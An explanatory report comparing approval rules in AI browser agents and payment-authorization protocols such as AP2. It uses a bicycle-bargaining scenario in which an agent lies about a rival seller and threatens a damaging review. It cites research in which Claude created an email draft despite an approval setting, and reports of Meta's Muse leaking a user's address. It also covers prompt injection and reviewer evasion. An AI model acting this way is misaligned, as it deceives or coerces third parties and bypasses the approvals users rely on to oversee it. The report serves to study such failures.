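OpenAI released its current agent, ChatGPT Work, in July 2026, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you and with you* (2026). It takes on tasks that last for hours and can use a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer instead of the user's own. Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's extension for Google's browser. Google has its own Chrome agent, auto browse, and offers developers a Computer Use tool for building agents that click and type.

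### What the agents must ask about

The table draws on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and *Computer use*. The dates show when each company's documentation contained these rules.

| Product | Asks the user before | Refuses, or leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
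| ChatGPT cloud browser (autumn 2026) | Actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment | Signing in |
| Claude in Chrome (August 2026) | Entering sensitive information, granting authorizations, changing permission settings; in manual mode, every action | Purchases and other financial transactions, new accounts, permanent deletions |
| Chrome auto browse (August 2026) | Starting a task, sending communications, submitting web forms, changing the user's data, scheduling events, opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | The last step of a payment, terms of service, new accounts |
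| Gemini Computer Use (September 2026) | Payments, messages, legal terms and contracts, new accounts, changes to files or sensitive records | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on payment. In July 2026, OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or pay, and tasks that needed either stopped at that point. By autumn, users could sign in for it, and OpenAI listed payments among the actions the browser would ask users to confirm first. When Anthropic launched its Chrome extension in August 2025, Claude asked before purchasing, publishing or sharing personal data, according to Neowin's *Claude for Chrome can take actions on your behalf within the browser*. A year later, Anthropic prohibited Claude from buying anything in any mode.

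On 28 January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google's auto browse required the user to press the buy button. In its launch announcement, *The new era of browsing*, however, Google wrote that the agent would either ask for confirmation or have the user complete the purchase. By August, Google said only that Gemini "may ask you to take over" to finalize a payment. It also warned that Gemini might buy something without permission, and told users they were responsible for unexpected purchases.

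Users who take over at checkout see the shop's own page. This is an advantage over a confirmation prompt, which may repeat the agent's mistakes, such as the wrong total Operator reported for Geoffrey Fowler's eggs.

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues left open whether an agent should always need the user's approval to form a contract. Two of the products now require it, at least at the moment when the agent commits the user. Google's Computer Use tool has a category for "legally binding contracts", which the model may not accept by itself, and OpenAI requires confirmation before legal commitments.

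The companies agree less about messages. Both Google products ask the user before sending one. The French company Mistral has an agent that is also called Work, and Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's rule for the cloud browser doesn't mention messages, so it covers them only if they are hard to reverse or create a commitment. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic has one list of actions that always need permission and another of actions that Claude may never take. The second list includes permanently deleting messages, but neither list mentions sending them.

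### Who decides, and who can switch the prompts off

For a list of approval triggers to work, something has to recognize when a particular click matches one. With Operator, the model had to do this itself. Google's Computer Use tool adds an internal safety system that labels each action the model proposes as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. The developer's program receives the label and, if confirmation is needed, has to ask the user for it.

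That leaves the last step to the developer. Google tells developers to ask the user, but its sample function prints a notice and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is a placeholder, and a comment beside it mentions the alternative, "TERMINATE", but a developer who copied it unchanged would have an agent that confirms its own purchases.

Developers can also disable some of Google's safety categories. For example, an agent that manages files on a company server may have no reason to ask before each change. On 25 June 2026, Google added a warning that the system may still require confirmation in a disabled category, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. The person whose money is at stake may have no say in these settings, because the developer chooses them.

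Claude in Chrome lets the user choose among three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action, although the user can allow all actions on one website. In an older version of the side panel, the user instead approves a plan, and Claude may then act within it. In automatic mode, Claude reviews its own actions for safety and asks only when the review finds a problem. In the third mode, Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic says the bans and the short list of actions needing explicit permission apply in all three modes. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* adds that Claude asks before it opens financial sites.

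OpenAI separates access to websites from approval of important actions. Users can review every new website, let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or allow all websites. None of these choices removes the confirmation before a payment or booking. But ChatGPT Work can also act through connected apps instead of the browser, such as an email account, and these apps have their own settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Allow all actions" option for some individual apps, which removes the additional prompts and which OpenAI labels as carrying elevated risk. Whether a message to a seller needs approval could therefore depend on whether the agent sends it through a web page or an app.

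For its predecessor, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still promised confirmations for "high-impact actions" in June 2026. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, noted in its 2025 entry that ChatGPT agent could sometimes carry on when a user did not respond to a request for feedback, though it listed checking out a shopping cart as a step that needs the user. Carrying on might be acceptable when the unanswered question is about colour, but an agent that accepts an offer because the user did not respond does not have the user's approval.

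Google's help page for auto browse describes a switch that turns off the whole feature, but none that turns off only its confirmations. It also doesn't specify which part of the system decides when to ask. None of the four documents in the table gives a measured confirmation rate to compare with Operator's 92%. Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask", which accurately presents these confirmations as goals that the software may not always meet.

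### Testing the permission settings

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) of the University of Washington tested whether five commercial agents followed the settings their users chose. The tests, run in late May and early June 2026, covered the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and two desktop agents, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex.

The researchers created fresh accounts, looked through the menus for permission settings and granted a few permissions. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment, and the desktop agents access to a folder of files. They then gave each agent tasks that its settings should have allowed, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent could still use it.

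Four of the five agents relied at least partly on frequent permission prompts. The ChatGPT chatbot was the strictest, prompting the user before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode was the exception, because its remote browser had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking, while the chatbot needed permission. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise of confirmations for high-impact actions, since opening a mailbox may not count as one. But the model determined when confirmations appeared, and users had no setting to change that.

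The most serious finding was that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. That setting belongs to a menu of permissions for each kind of action, which Anthropic had described in April. The browser's technical log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their original request.

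Michael and Roesner concluded that a model sometimes reviewed the action in the user's place without telling them. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. Their paper records no reply. Users could turn this behaviour off only by removing Claude's access to the tool.

The experiment is limited because a draft stays in the user's mailbox, and the researchers do not report that Claude sent an email without approval. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and outsiders can't inspect Claude's code. The log entry is better evidence because it shows that the software treated approval as unnecessary while the menu listed it as required. A user who relied on that menu to check an agent's offers would have had no reason to suspect the discrepancy.

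Once a user gave Claude Cowork access to a folder, the session kept that access whenever the user reopened it, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. In Codex, automatic review was a visible setting, off by default, but it applied to every tool in a session, so a user could not have a model review file changes while personally approving emails.

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research proposals and systems for user permissions. Twelve tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting users write rules in ordinary language. Eleven expressed the rules in a precise formal language. Twelve enforced the rules through fixed code or the user's own decisions, so that a model could not override them. None of the 21 combined all three features.

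The survey also recorded what each system was supposed to protect. Most designers who specified this were worried about private data leaking or the agent being diverted from its task. An agent could bully a seller into a lower price without leaking the user's data or straying from the task.

### Automatic review in place of approval

Automatic review lets a model make some decisions in the user's place. OpenAI added it to Codex in April 2026, and its engineers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explained the design in the post *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex is mainly a coding agent, but PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* describes it as the technical centre of ChatGPT Work.

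Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit some of them and run commands. It needs approval to do anything else. With automatic review switched on, a second model evaluates each request based on what the user wanted, the security rules and the likely effect. If the second model rejects a request, it gives a reason and Codex can look for a safer method, but repeated rejections stop the task.

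The reviewer is kept separate from the main agent because the main agent has to finish the task and may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request.

OpenAI illustrates the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of the seven cases, so only three requests reached a person. This is a 240-fold reduction, and OpenAI's general estimate is about 200-fold.

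The main argument for automatic review comes from how people behave without it. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users gave Codex full access to avoid approval prompts, and that a sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Others approved commands they did not understand. If people mostly click yes, a reviewer that reads every request could catch more dangerous actions than they do.

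In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by sending data the user had not meant to share. It refused 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions tried to make the agent steal secrets, upload data or run malicious code. That rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included destructive deletions and tampering, although OpenAI considered most of the additional misses minor. These are good results for a filter, but the examples were constructed, and people who tried to deceive the reviewer found ways to do so.

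OpenAI measured a 99.1% approval rate on real requests that users had approved. This rate measures how rarely the reviewer would have interrupted people who were going to say yes, but not whether those approvals were right.

Automatic review, however accurate, also faces the objection that approval lets users make choices as well as catch mistakes. A reviewer can check that a $360 offer is below the user's $400 limit, but it can't determine whether the user would rather wait a week for a cheaper bicycle unless the user has said so. A user also hasn't agreed to a lie just because a second model classified the message as safe to send. Automatic review can enforce advance authorization if the user's limits are clear, but otherwise it relies on a prediction of what the user would have decided.

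According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the user still decides whether Codex may operate an app on their computer. However, the automatic reviewer can decide on calls to connected tools that would otherwise need the user's approval, and those could include a tool for sending messages.

Anthropic has gone further in the browser, where automatic mode was the default in the newer side panel of Claude in Chrome by August 2026. Unlike the hidden review that Michael and Roesner found, this mode at least has a name and users can switch out of it. Anthropic advises users to watch closely or return to manual approval when money or "messages sent as you" are involved. Bargaining consists almost entirely of such messages, but many users will never change the default.

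### Offers, false claims and threats

None of the four products lists offers, haggling or threats among the actions that trigger a request for approval, though broader categories may cover them. Google's Chrome agent has the most useful category for offers, because it aims to ask before "submitting web forms" as well as before sending communications. This rule covers a $320 offer entered in a marketplace's offer box, even without a written message.

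Google also comes closest to a rule about lying. Its sample instructions for developers' agents require the user's confirmation for "any action that involves misrepresentation or impersonation". Read literally, this covers a false claim about a rival seller. But Google's examples are creating a fan account and posting as someone else, so a model may well apply the rule only to identity. The model would also have to detect that its own claim was false, and a user who wants the lower price could still approve it.

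The table shows how the rules apply to the bicycle, with Claude in its default automatic mode and every safety category switched on in Google's developer tool.

| Act | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Chrome auto browse | Gemini Computer Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about condition | Probably does not stop it | Model reviews it | Stops it as a message | Stops it as a message |
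| 2 and 3. Offers of $320 and $360 | Stops them if it treats an offer as a commitment | Model reviews them | Stops them as messages or forms | Stops them as messages |
| 4. False claim of another seller | Probably does not stop it | Model reviews it | Stops it as a message | Stops it as a message |
| 5. Threat of a damaging review | Unclear: a threat is hard to take back but commits the user to nothing | Model reviews it | Stops it as a message | Stops it as a message |
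| 6. Acceptance at $380 | Stops it as a commitment | Forbids it if acceptance counts as a purchase; otherwise a model reviews it | Stops it as a message | Stops it as a message or contract |
| 7. Payment | Stops it | Forbids it | Leaves it to the user | Stops it |

Some entries for ChatGPT are uncertain because its rule depends on whether an action commits the user. OpenAI suggests asking the cloud browser to "request quotes from businesses". Requesting a quote doesn't commit the user, and neither does lying about a better quote from another seller. Making an offer that the seller can accept does commit the user, but the model has to infer this from a rule whose examples are bookings and payments.

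Claude in Chrome has the strictest rule on payment but, by default, one of the loosest on the steps before it. The user has to pay for the bicycle personally and can still refuse the price. By then, however, Claude may have sent the seller a threat that no one approved. Claude's training might keep it from writing a threat, and the safety review might block one, but Anthropic describes that review as a check for dangers such as data theft and planted instructions. OpenAI similarly says its reviewer for Codex looks for serious harm "to the user or organization", a description that leaves out the seller.

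An agent's messages can also harm its own user. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 Guardian report that Muse, Meta's AI agent, gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. A rule about payments would not have helped him because he was not the one paying.

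## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: purchases authorized by signature

With a browser agent, the user relies on the agent, or the software around it, to ask before buying. The shop receives an ordinary order and cannot tell whether anyone approved it. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the agent must show the shop and the payment firms a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user authorized, and they refuse any purchase it doesn't cover. This check resembles the airline's safeguard in Shavit and colleagues' cheesecake example.

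A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a document with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and that nobody has changed the document since.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. It was working with more than 60 other companies, including American Express, PayPal and Salesforce, according to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, reorganized the mandates and added purchases made while the user is away.

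### The September 2025 version

The original AP2 specification, version 0.1, has three kinds of mandate:

- An intent mandate describes what the user wants to buy.
- A cart mandate gives the exact items, price, delivery address and payment method. The merchant signs the cart to promise that it will fulfil the order, and the user then signs to approve it.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the user's bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

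A user who is present signs the final cart, while one who plans to be away signs the intent mandate instead, and the agent shops under that authorization.

A yes-or-no field called `user_cart_confirmation_required` determines whether the user must still confirm the cart, according to docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, which documents a third-party version of the data format. If the field is false, the agent can buy without further approval once the purchase meets the user's conditions. The field is true by default and must be true if the user has not signed the intent mandate. The cart has a field of the same name, which lets the merchant require confirmation too.

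The intent mandate in this version of the format has fields for merchants, product numbers, refundability and an expiry date, but none for price. A $400 limit would have to go into the written description, and somebody would have to interpret it. One example from the official documentation, reproduced on docs.rs, turns off confirmation for "some cool red shoes in my size" without naming a merchant, product or maximum price. It requires that the shoes be refundable, but spells that field's name differently from the third-party software. A program built on that software would therefore ignore the refund condition without warning.

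The merchant also sees the intent mandate, which puts a user who wants to bargain at a disadvantage. In an example from AP2, a user wants a jacket in a green that is out of stock and will pay up to 20% more for it. The agent puts this in a signed intent mandate, and the merchant's agent replies with a higher-priced offer. That may suit a user who badly wants the jacket, but in the bicycle example the mandate would reveal the user's $400 limit to the seller.

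Merchants can also bring the user back into a purchase. Suppose a user authorizes up to $1,000 for two concert tickets near the stage, and three kinds of seat qualify. The merchant can insist that the user choose, or it can sell the cheapest. Under AP2, merchants are expected to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers, so whether the user gets a final say here depends partly on the seller's commercial interests.

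### Mandates and roles in version 0.2

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces the intent and cart mandates with a checkout mandate, which authorizes the purchase. A payment mandate authorizes the payment for it. Either mandate can be open, which means it sets limits for a purchase not yet chosen, or closed, which means it covers one exact purchase.

| | Open | Closed |
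|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the merchant | Which items the agent may buy, and from whom | One exact checkout |
| Payment mandate, for the payment firms | How much the agent may pay, to whom, when and by what method | One exact payment |

This division helps a user who bargains, because the $400 limit now belongs in the payment mandate, which the agent sends to the payment firms after agreeing on a price. A seller that processes its own payments, as AP2 allows, may still learn the limit afterwards and could use it the next time the same user wants to buy something.

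AP2 defines five roles, and one company can play several or even all of them:

- The shopping agent finds products, builds the checkout and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant provides the checkout and completes it.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.
- The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads a mandate and agrees to it.

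The trusted surface must not contain a language model or pass any of its work to one. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a potential attacker. If a model controlled the approval screen, it could display $380 and obtain a signature for $480. This might result from planted text or from an ordinary mistake, like the wrong total Operator reported for Fowler's eggs. Conventional code that copies the total from the merchant's signed checkout doesn't make that kind of error.

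For the same reason, merchants and payment firms must verify mandates with deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. This applies even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to customers.

The trusted surface may make the "user's signature" with a digital credential that an outside issuer gave the user. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent displays the approval screen and signs with its own key, so the signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's consent. AP2 requires the company to keep the key out of the model's reach, but the merchant still has to trust the company's screen. Michael and Roesner found that Claude could create an email draft without asking, although the user's settings required approval. A similar fault in a company's approval screen could produce valid signatures for purchases that no user had seen.

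### The bicycle with the user present

Suppose the bicycle seller is a shop that supports AP2. With the user present, the purchase would go like this:

1. The user asks for the bicycle. The agent bargains with the shop and they settle on $380.
2. The shop creates a checkout listing the bicycle and the price, and signs it.
3. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the user has, and picks one.
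4. The agent fills in a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and passes them to the trusted surface.
5. The trusted surface displays them. The user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both.
6. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its own checkout, and its processor checks the payment.
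8. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If the shop changed the price to $390 after the user signed, the new checkout's hash would not match the one in the mandates.

This works much like ratification, since the user can still reject the deal. AP2 makes the shop wait for a mandate before completing the sale. But the agent can write "we accept" at step 1, and whether that message already binds the user depends on contract law.

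The trusted surface shows the user the mandates but not the conversation that led to them. At step 5, a user whose agent had threatened the shop would see a bicycle, the shop's name and a price of $380.

### The bicycle with the user absent

If the user wants to leave, the agent needs open mandates first:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for this bicycle from this shop, and an open payment mandate for up to $400.
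2. The trusted surface displays these limits. The user confirms them, the trusted surface signs, and the user leaves.
3. The agent bargains, and the shop signs a checkout for $380.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that exact purchase.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks that $380 is within the limit and that the money is going to the right shop, and then issues the token.
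6. The shop receives the open and closed checkout mandates. It checks that it is an allowed merchant and that the bicycle is an allowed item.
7. The processor checks the payment, and the receipts follow as before.

The user has now authorized the purchase in advance, and nobody asks them to approve the final price. If the shop can't tell whether the checkout meets the limits, it can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, which may bring the user back to approve the checkout directly.

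One of AP2's three safeguards against misuse of an open mandate is expiry. The specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. An hour is enough to buy a limited-edition shoe, the documentation's example, but the mandate would expire before a bicycle shop replied the next morning. A user who allows a week gives the agent more time to bargain, but also to do something the user would have stopped.

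The open mandate must also contain the agent's public key. A thief who copies the mandate can't use it, because only the agent has the secret key needed to sign a matching closed mandate. This doesn't protect against misbehavior by the agent itself, so AP2 suggests having conventional code check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key.

An agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. Without this rule, an agent authorized to buy one bicycle could buy one from each of two shops and spend $760. The agent's own software must follow the rule. Payment firms may also reject overlapping mandates but aren't required to. The rule doesn't stop the agent from making offers to both shops at once. If both accepted an offer of $360, the agent could pay only one of them, and the other would go unpaid.

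### The limits a user can sign

A constraint is a limit written in a form that software can check. AP2 defines ten types.

| Mandate | Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Who may sell |
| Checkout | Line items | Which products, and how many of each |
| Payment | Allowed payees | Who may receive the money |
| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | Which card or account the agent may use |
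| Payment | Allowed payment initiation providers | Which firms may start the payment for the user |
| Payment | Amount range | The size of one payment |
| Payment | Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate |
| Payment | Budget | Total spending across repeated payments |
| Payment | Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to |
| Payment | Execution date | When the payment may happen |

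The line-items constraint works like a shopping list with alternatives. In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and one pair of socks. Every entry on the list must match an item in the checkout, and the checkout may contain nothing else, so a checkout with both styles of shoes fails.

The list identifies products by number, so it can specify a particular bicycle but not "any used bicycle in good condition". Constraints are optional, so the user could leave this one out, but the mandate would then cover anything the shop sells for up to $400.

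None of the ten constraints concerns negotiation, so none limits what the agent may offer, how quickly it may concede, or what it may claim or threaten. The documentation mentions "price negotiation" among agents' future tasks and describes the checkout as something the agent and the merchant have negotiated. But AP2 secures only the resulting purchase and leaves the communication between agent and merchant to a separate commerce protocol, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. The plans for version 0.1 listed support for live negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents as a long-term goal.

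In version 0.1, a user could have written "don't lie to the seller" in the description, although no fixed rule could have checked it. Software can reliably check the limits in version 0.2, but that version gives the user no standard way to forbid lying to the seller. It also requires verifiers to reject any constraint they don't recognize, so a condition can't silently disappear like the refund requirement for the red shoes.

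### Why a $400 limit passes a $380 checkout

For a payment of *a*, the amount-range constraint requires the right currency and

min ≤ *a* ≤ max

AP2 counts in cents, so the check for the bicycle is 0 ≤ 38,000 ≤ 40,000, and the payment passes. (One example in the documentation has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. An implementer who confused the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.)

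The other checks also use only the mandates, the checkout and a record of earlier payments, not the messages between the agent and the shop. If an honest negotiation and a threatening one end in the same $380 checkout, the verifiers receive the same information about the deal and must reach the same result. Stronger signatures would not change this. AP2's documentation doesn't discuss threats to merchants, but this conclusion follows from its published rules.

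A price limit can even favour an agent that makes threats. Suppose another shop would not willingly sell the bicycle for less than $420, which is above the user's limit. An honest agent could not buy it, but an agent that got the price down to $380 by threatening a damaging review could.

According to AP2's documentation, even if planted text makes the agent choose badly, the constraints keep the possible damage "strictly bounded". The most the user can lose on the bicycle is $400. The documentation covers threats involving stolen, altered or reused mandates, stolen payment credentials, bad purchases and double spending, but not an agent that bullies a merchant.

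The table applies version 0.2 to the seven acts.

| Act | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about condition | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| 2 and 3. Offers of $320 and $360 | Does not stop them | Does not stop them |
| 4. False claim of another seller | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| 5. Threat of a damaging review | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| 6. Acceptance at $380 | Stops the checkout, but not a message accepting the price | Allows it |
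| 7. Payment | Stops it | Allows it up to $400 |

The agent could even offer $450, which is above the limit, and the shop could accept. The credential provider would refuse the payment only afterward.

The signed records may also make a bad deal look better than it was. In a dispute, the parties can produce the shop's signed checkout, the mandates and the receipts. If the agent had threatened the shop, these records would all be genuine but none would show the threat, so the shop would have to produce the messages itself. In one scenario in the version 0.1 specification, an agent picks blue shoes instead of red, the user approves the cart anyway, and the signed cart is the key evidence. A user who signs without reading therefore creates evidence for the other side, although AP2 describes its list of dispute scenarios as a guide and leaves liability to the payment networks.

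### What a bargaining constraint would need

Developers can add new constraints to AP2. Each needs a unique type name, a schema that lists its fields and shows which the agent can keep hidden, and an algorithm for evaluating it. No published constraint covers bargaining, so the examples here are inferences from those rules.

A minimum discount would be fairly easy. Its type could be `com.example.minimum_discount`, and its schema could have one field, the discount *d*. The algorithm would check that

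final price ≤ (1 − *d*) × asking price

With *d* = 15% and an asking price of $450, the highest allowed price is $382.50, so $380 passes. The shop's signed checkout would have to include the asking price, which AP2 permits because it doesn't prescribe the checkout's contents. The shop could cheat by raising the asking price first, but the verifier could at least do the calculation from what it receives.

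A ban on threats would be much harder. Naming the type is easy, but the schema would also need to refer to the whole conversation, perhaps through a hash that both sides had signed, so that neither could leave out a message. The schema would still miss a threat made by telephone or from another email account.

The algorithm would then have to decide whether any message was a threat. A list of forbidden words would miss "it would be a shame if your customers heard about this". A language model could judge such a sentence better, but AP2 requires deterministic code for verification. An independent reviewer could use a model to read the conversation and sign a certificate. The verifier's code could check that signature, but the result would be only as reliable as the reviewer.

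Someone would also have to apply the test. The credential provider doesn't have the messages, and sending them would conflict with AP2's aim of sharing as little data as possible. The shop has them because it received the threat, but it might be frightened enough to let the purchase through. A shop willing to resist the agent could already refuse to sign the checkout without the test. A shop that regretted the price could also claim a threat that never happened.

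Verifiers must reject constraints they don't recognize, so a user who signed the ban could buy only from shops that supported it. At other shops, the purchase would fail or the user would come back to approve the final checkout. In the second case, the user would see $380 on the screen, and the ban would no longer apply.

These checks would happen at checkout, after the shop had read the threat, so they could deny the agent its lower price but couldn't prevent the message. Preventing it would require authorization before each message was sent. AP2's documentation says its authorization model could apply to actions other than payments and allows new types of mandate. A marketplace could refuse to deliver any message without a closed mandate for that exact text. The user would then have to approve every message, as with Operator. If buyers entered offers as numbers, the marketplace could check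 each one against a signed maximum without asking the user again.

### Governance, adoption and criticism

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* describes this as a transfer of ownership. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group that works on payments. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another group that works on how agents prove whom they act for, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

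Google's donation of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance did not make it a FIDO standard. Help Net Security reported that FIDO's payments group would review and develop it together with Verifiable Intent, a related record of user authorization that Mastercard developed with Google. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 still has a pre-release number. FIDO could therefore add a bargaining constraint or a message mandate before the design is final, though the announced work covers only authentication, user instructions and payments.

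AP2's long list of partners is weak evidence of actual use. When Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) set out to test the security of version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*, they found no complete public deployment, so they built their own. AP2's sample agents use mock payment services. Its documentation recommends that merchants who want to sell through Google's AI products use the Universal Commerce Protocol, and add AP2 if they plan to accept purchases made while the user is absent. There is therefore no record yet of how often real users sign without reading, or how often merchants call them back.

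Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight of them high in at least one of the setups they studied. These ratings assume no added protections, so a careful deployment should do better. Their broader criticism is that the signatures don't protect the product listings, search results and messages between agents that influence the mandate before anyone signs it. Someone who manipulates that information can obtain a valid mandate for a purchase the user never wanted. According to Aviv and colleagues, earlier researchers had already shown this with version 0.1, using planted text to change an agent's product rankings and leak user data.

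Because of the same gap, a threat to the seller can also go unrecorded, although Aviv and colleagues do not consider that case. They analyze six attacker goals, which concern unauthorized payments, manipulated or overextended mandates, leaked data, false denials and blocked purchases.

Massar, in *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, considers AP2 sound for a single transaction but objects that commerce continues after the payment. He also praises version 0.1 for preserving the user's original words in a field called "prompt playback", but the specification defines that field as the agent's understanding of the request. If the agent misunderstood the request, it would record that misunderstanding, and the user would have to notice the error before signing. Neither mandate in version 0.2 defines such a field.

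Merchants may not be able to rely on AP2 alone. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (1 October 2026) advises them not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner.

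## Other payment schemes and the Legal Context Protocol

AP2 and Mastercard's related scheme, Verifiable Intent, both give merchants a signature they can check. Merchants using the Agentic Commerce Protocol instead have to trust the company whose app the user is shopping in. In all of these schemes, the user is asked to approve a purchase or a spending limit, but not the agent's conversation with the seller.

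### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. ACP lets a user buy from a shop without leaving a chat. ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the merchant. Whenever the user changes the items, shipping or discounts, the merchant returns the full cart for ChatGPT to display, according to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*. The cart comes with links to documents such as the shop's terms of service.

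The user approves the cart by clicking "Buy", and the merchant can then accept or decline the order, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. The merchant's payment provider receives the card details and returns a single-use token. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, each token has an allowance that specifies a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. If the maximum for the bicycle were $380, the shop could not use the token to charge $390.

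The allowance resembles a closed AP2 payment mandate, but the user does not sign it. The payment request has fields for the card, the allowance, risk signals and a billing address, but none for a user's signature. The merchant therefore must trust that OpenAI displayed the right cart and received a real click from the user.

The payment company Adyen offers test and live connections for ACP, so merchants can already use it. OpenAI launched its first product based on the protocol, Instant Checkout, in autumn 2025 but soon moved away from that product, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

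### ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI released a wallet that lets its agents pay, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The wallet requires a security check for every purchase. It works first through dots, OpenAI's personal agent, for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro.

Before each purchase, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card. The wallet also keeps a record of what the user authorized. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, these tokens work with existing checkout pages, so merchants don't have to adopt a new protocol.

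A fingerprint is better evidence of consent than a click, because a model that controls a browser can click but can't provide a fingerprint. But a fingerprint doesn't ensure that the details on the approval screen are accurate. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) describes the agent itself as presenting the details for review. If the total comes from the agent and not from the merchant, the user could approve a wrong amount. AP2 reduces this risk by keeping language models off the approval screen.

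The user's approval does not guarantee that an order will go through. Banks and card networks still evaluate each payment, and their fraud systems may flag a legitimate agent's purchase as fraud. Some merchants also refuse agents outright. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets.

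OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Users would then authorize purchases in advance instead of checking each one, and would no longer see the items before paying.

### Mastercard and Visa

Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token and verifies that the buyer authorized the agent. Its Verifiable Intent records what the buyer authorized.

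Verifiable Intent offers two modes, immediate and autonomous, which correspond to AP2's closed and open mandates. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, in immediate mode the user signs the final checkout and payment. In autonomous mode, the user signs limits and the agent decides within those limits, which can cover the amount, the type of merchant, the period and the place. An immediate authorization lasts about 15 minutes and an autonomous one lasts from 24 hours to 30 days, according to the documentation of the Legal Context Protocol, a separate standard for recording the terms of agents' deals.

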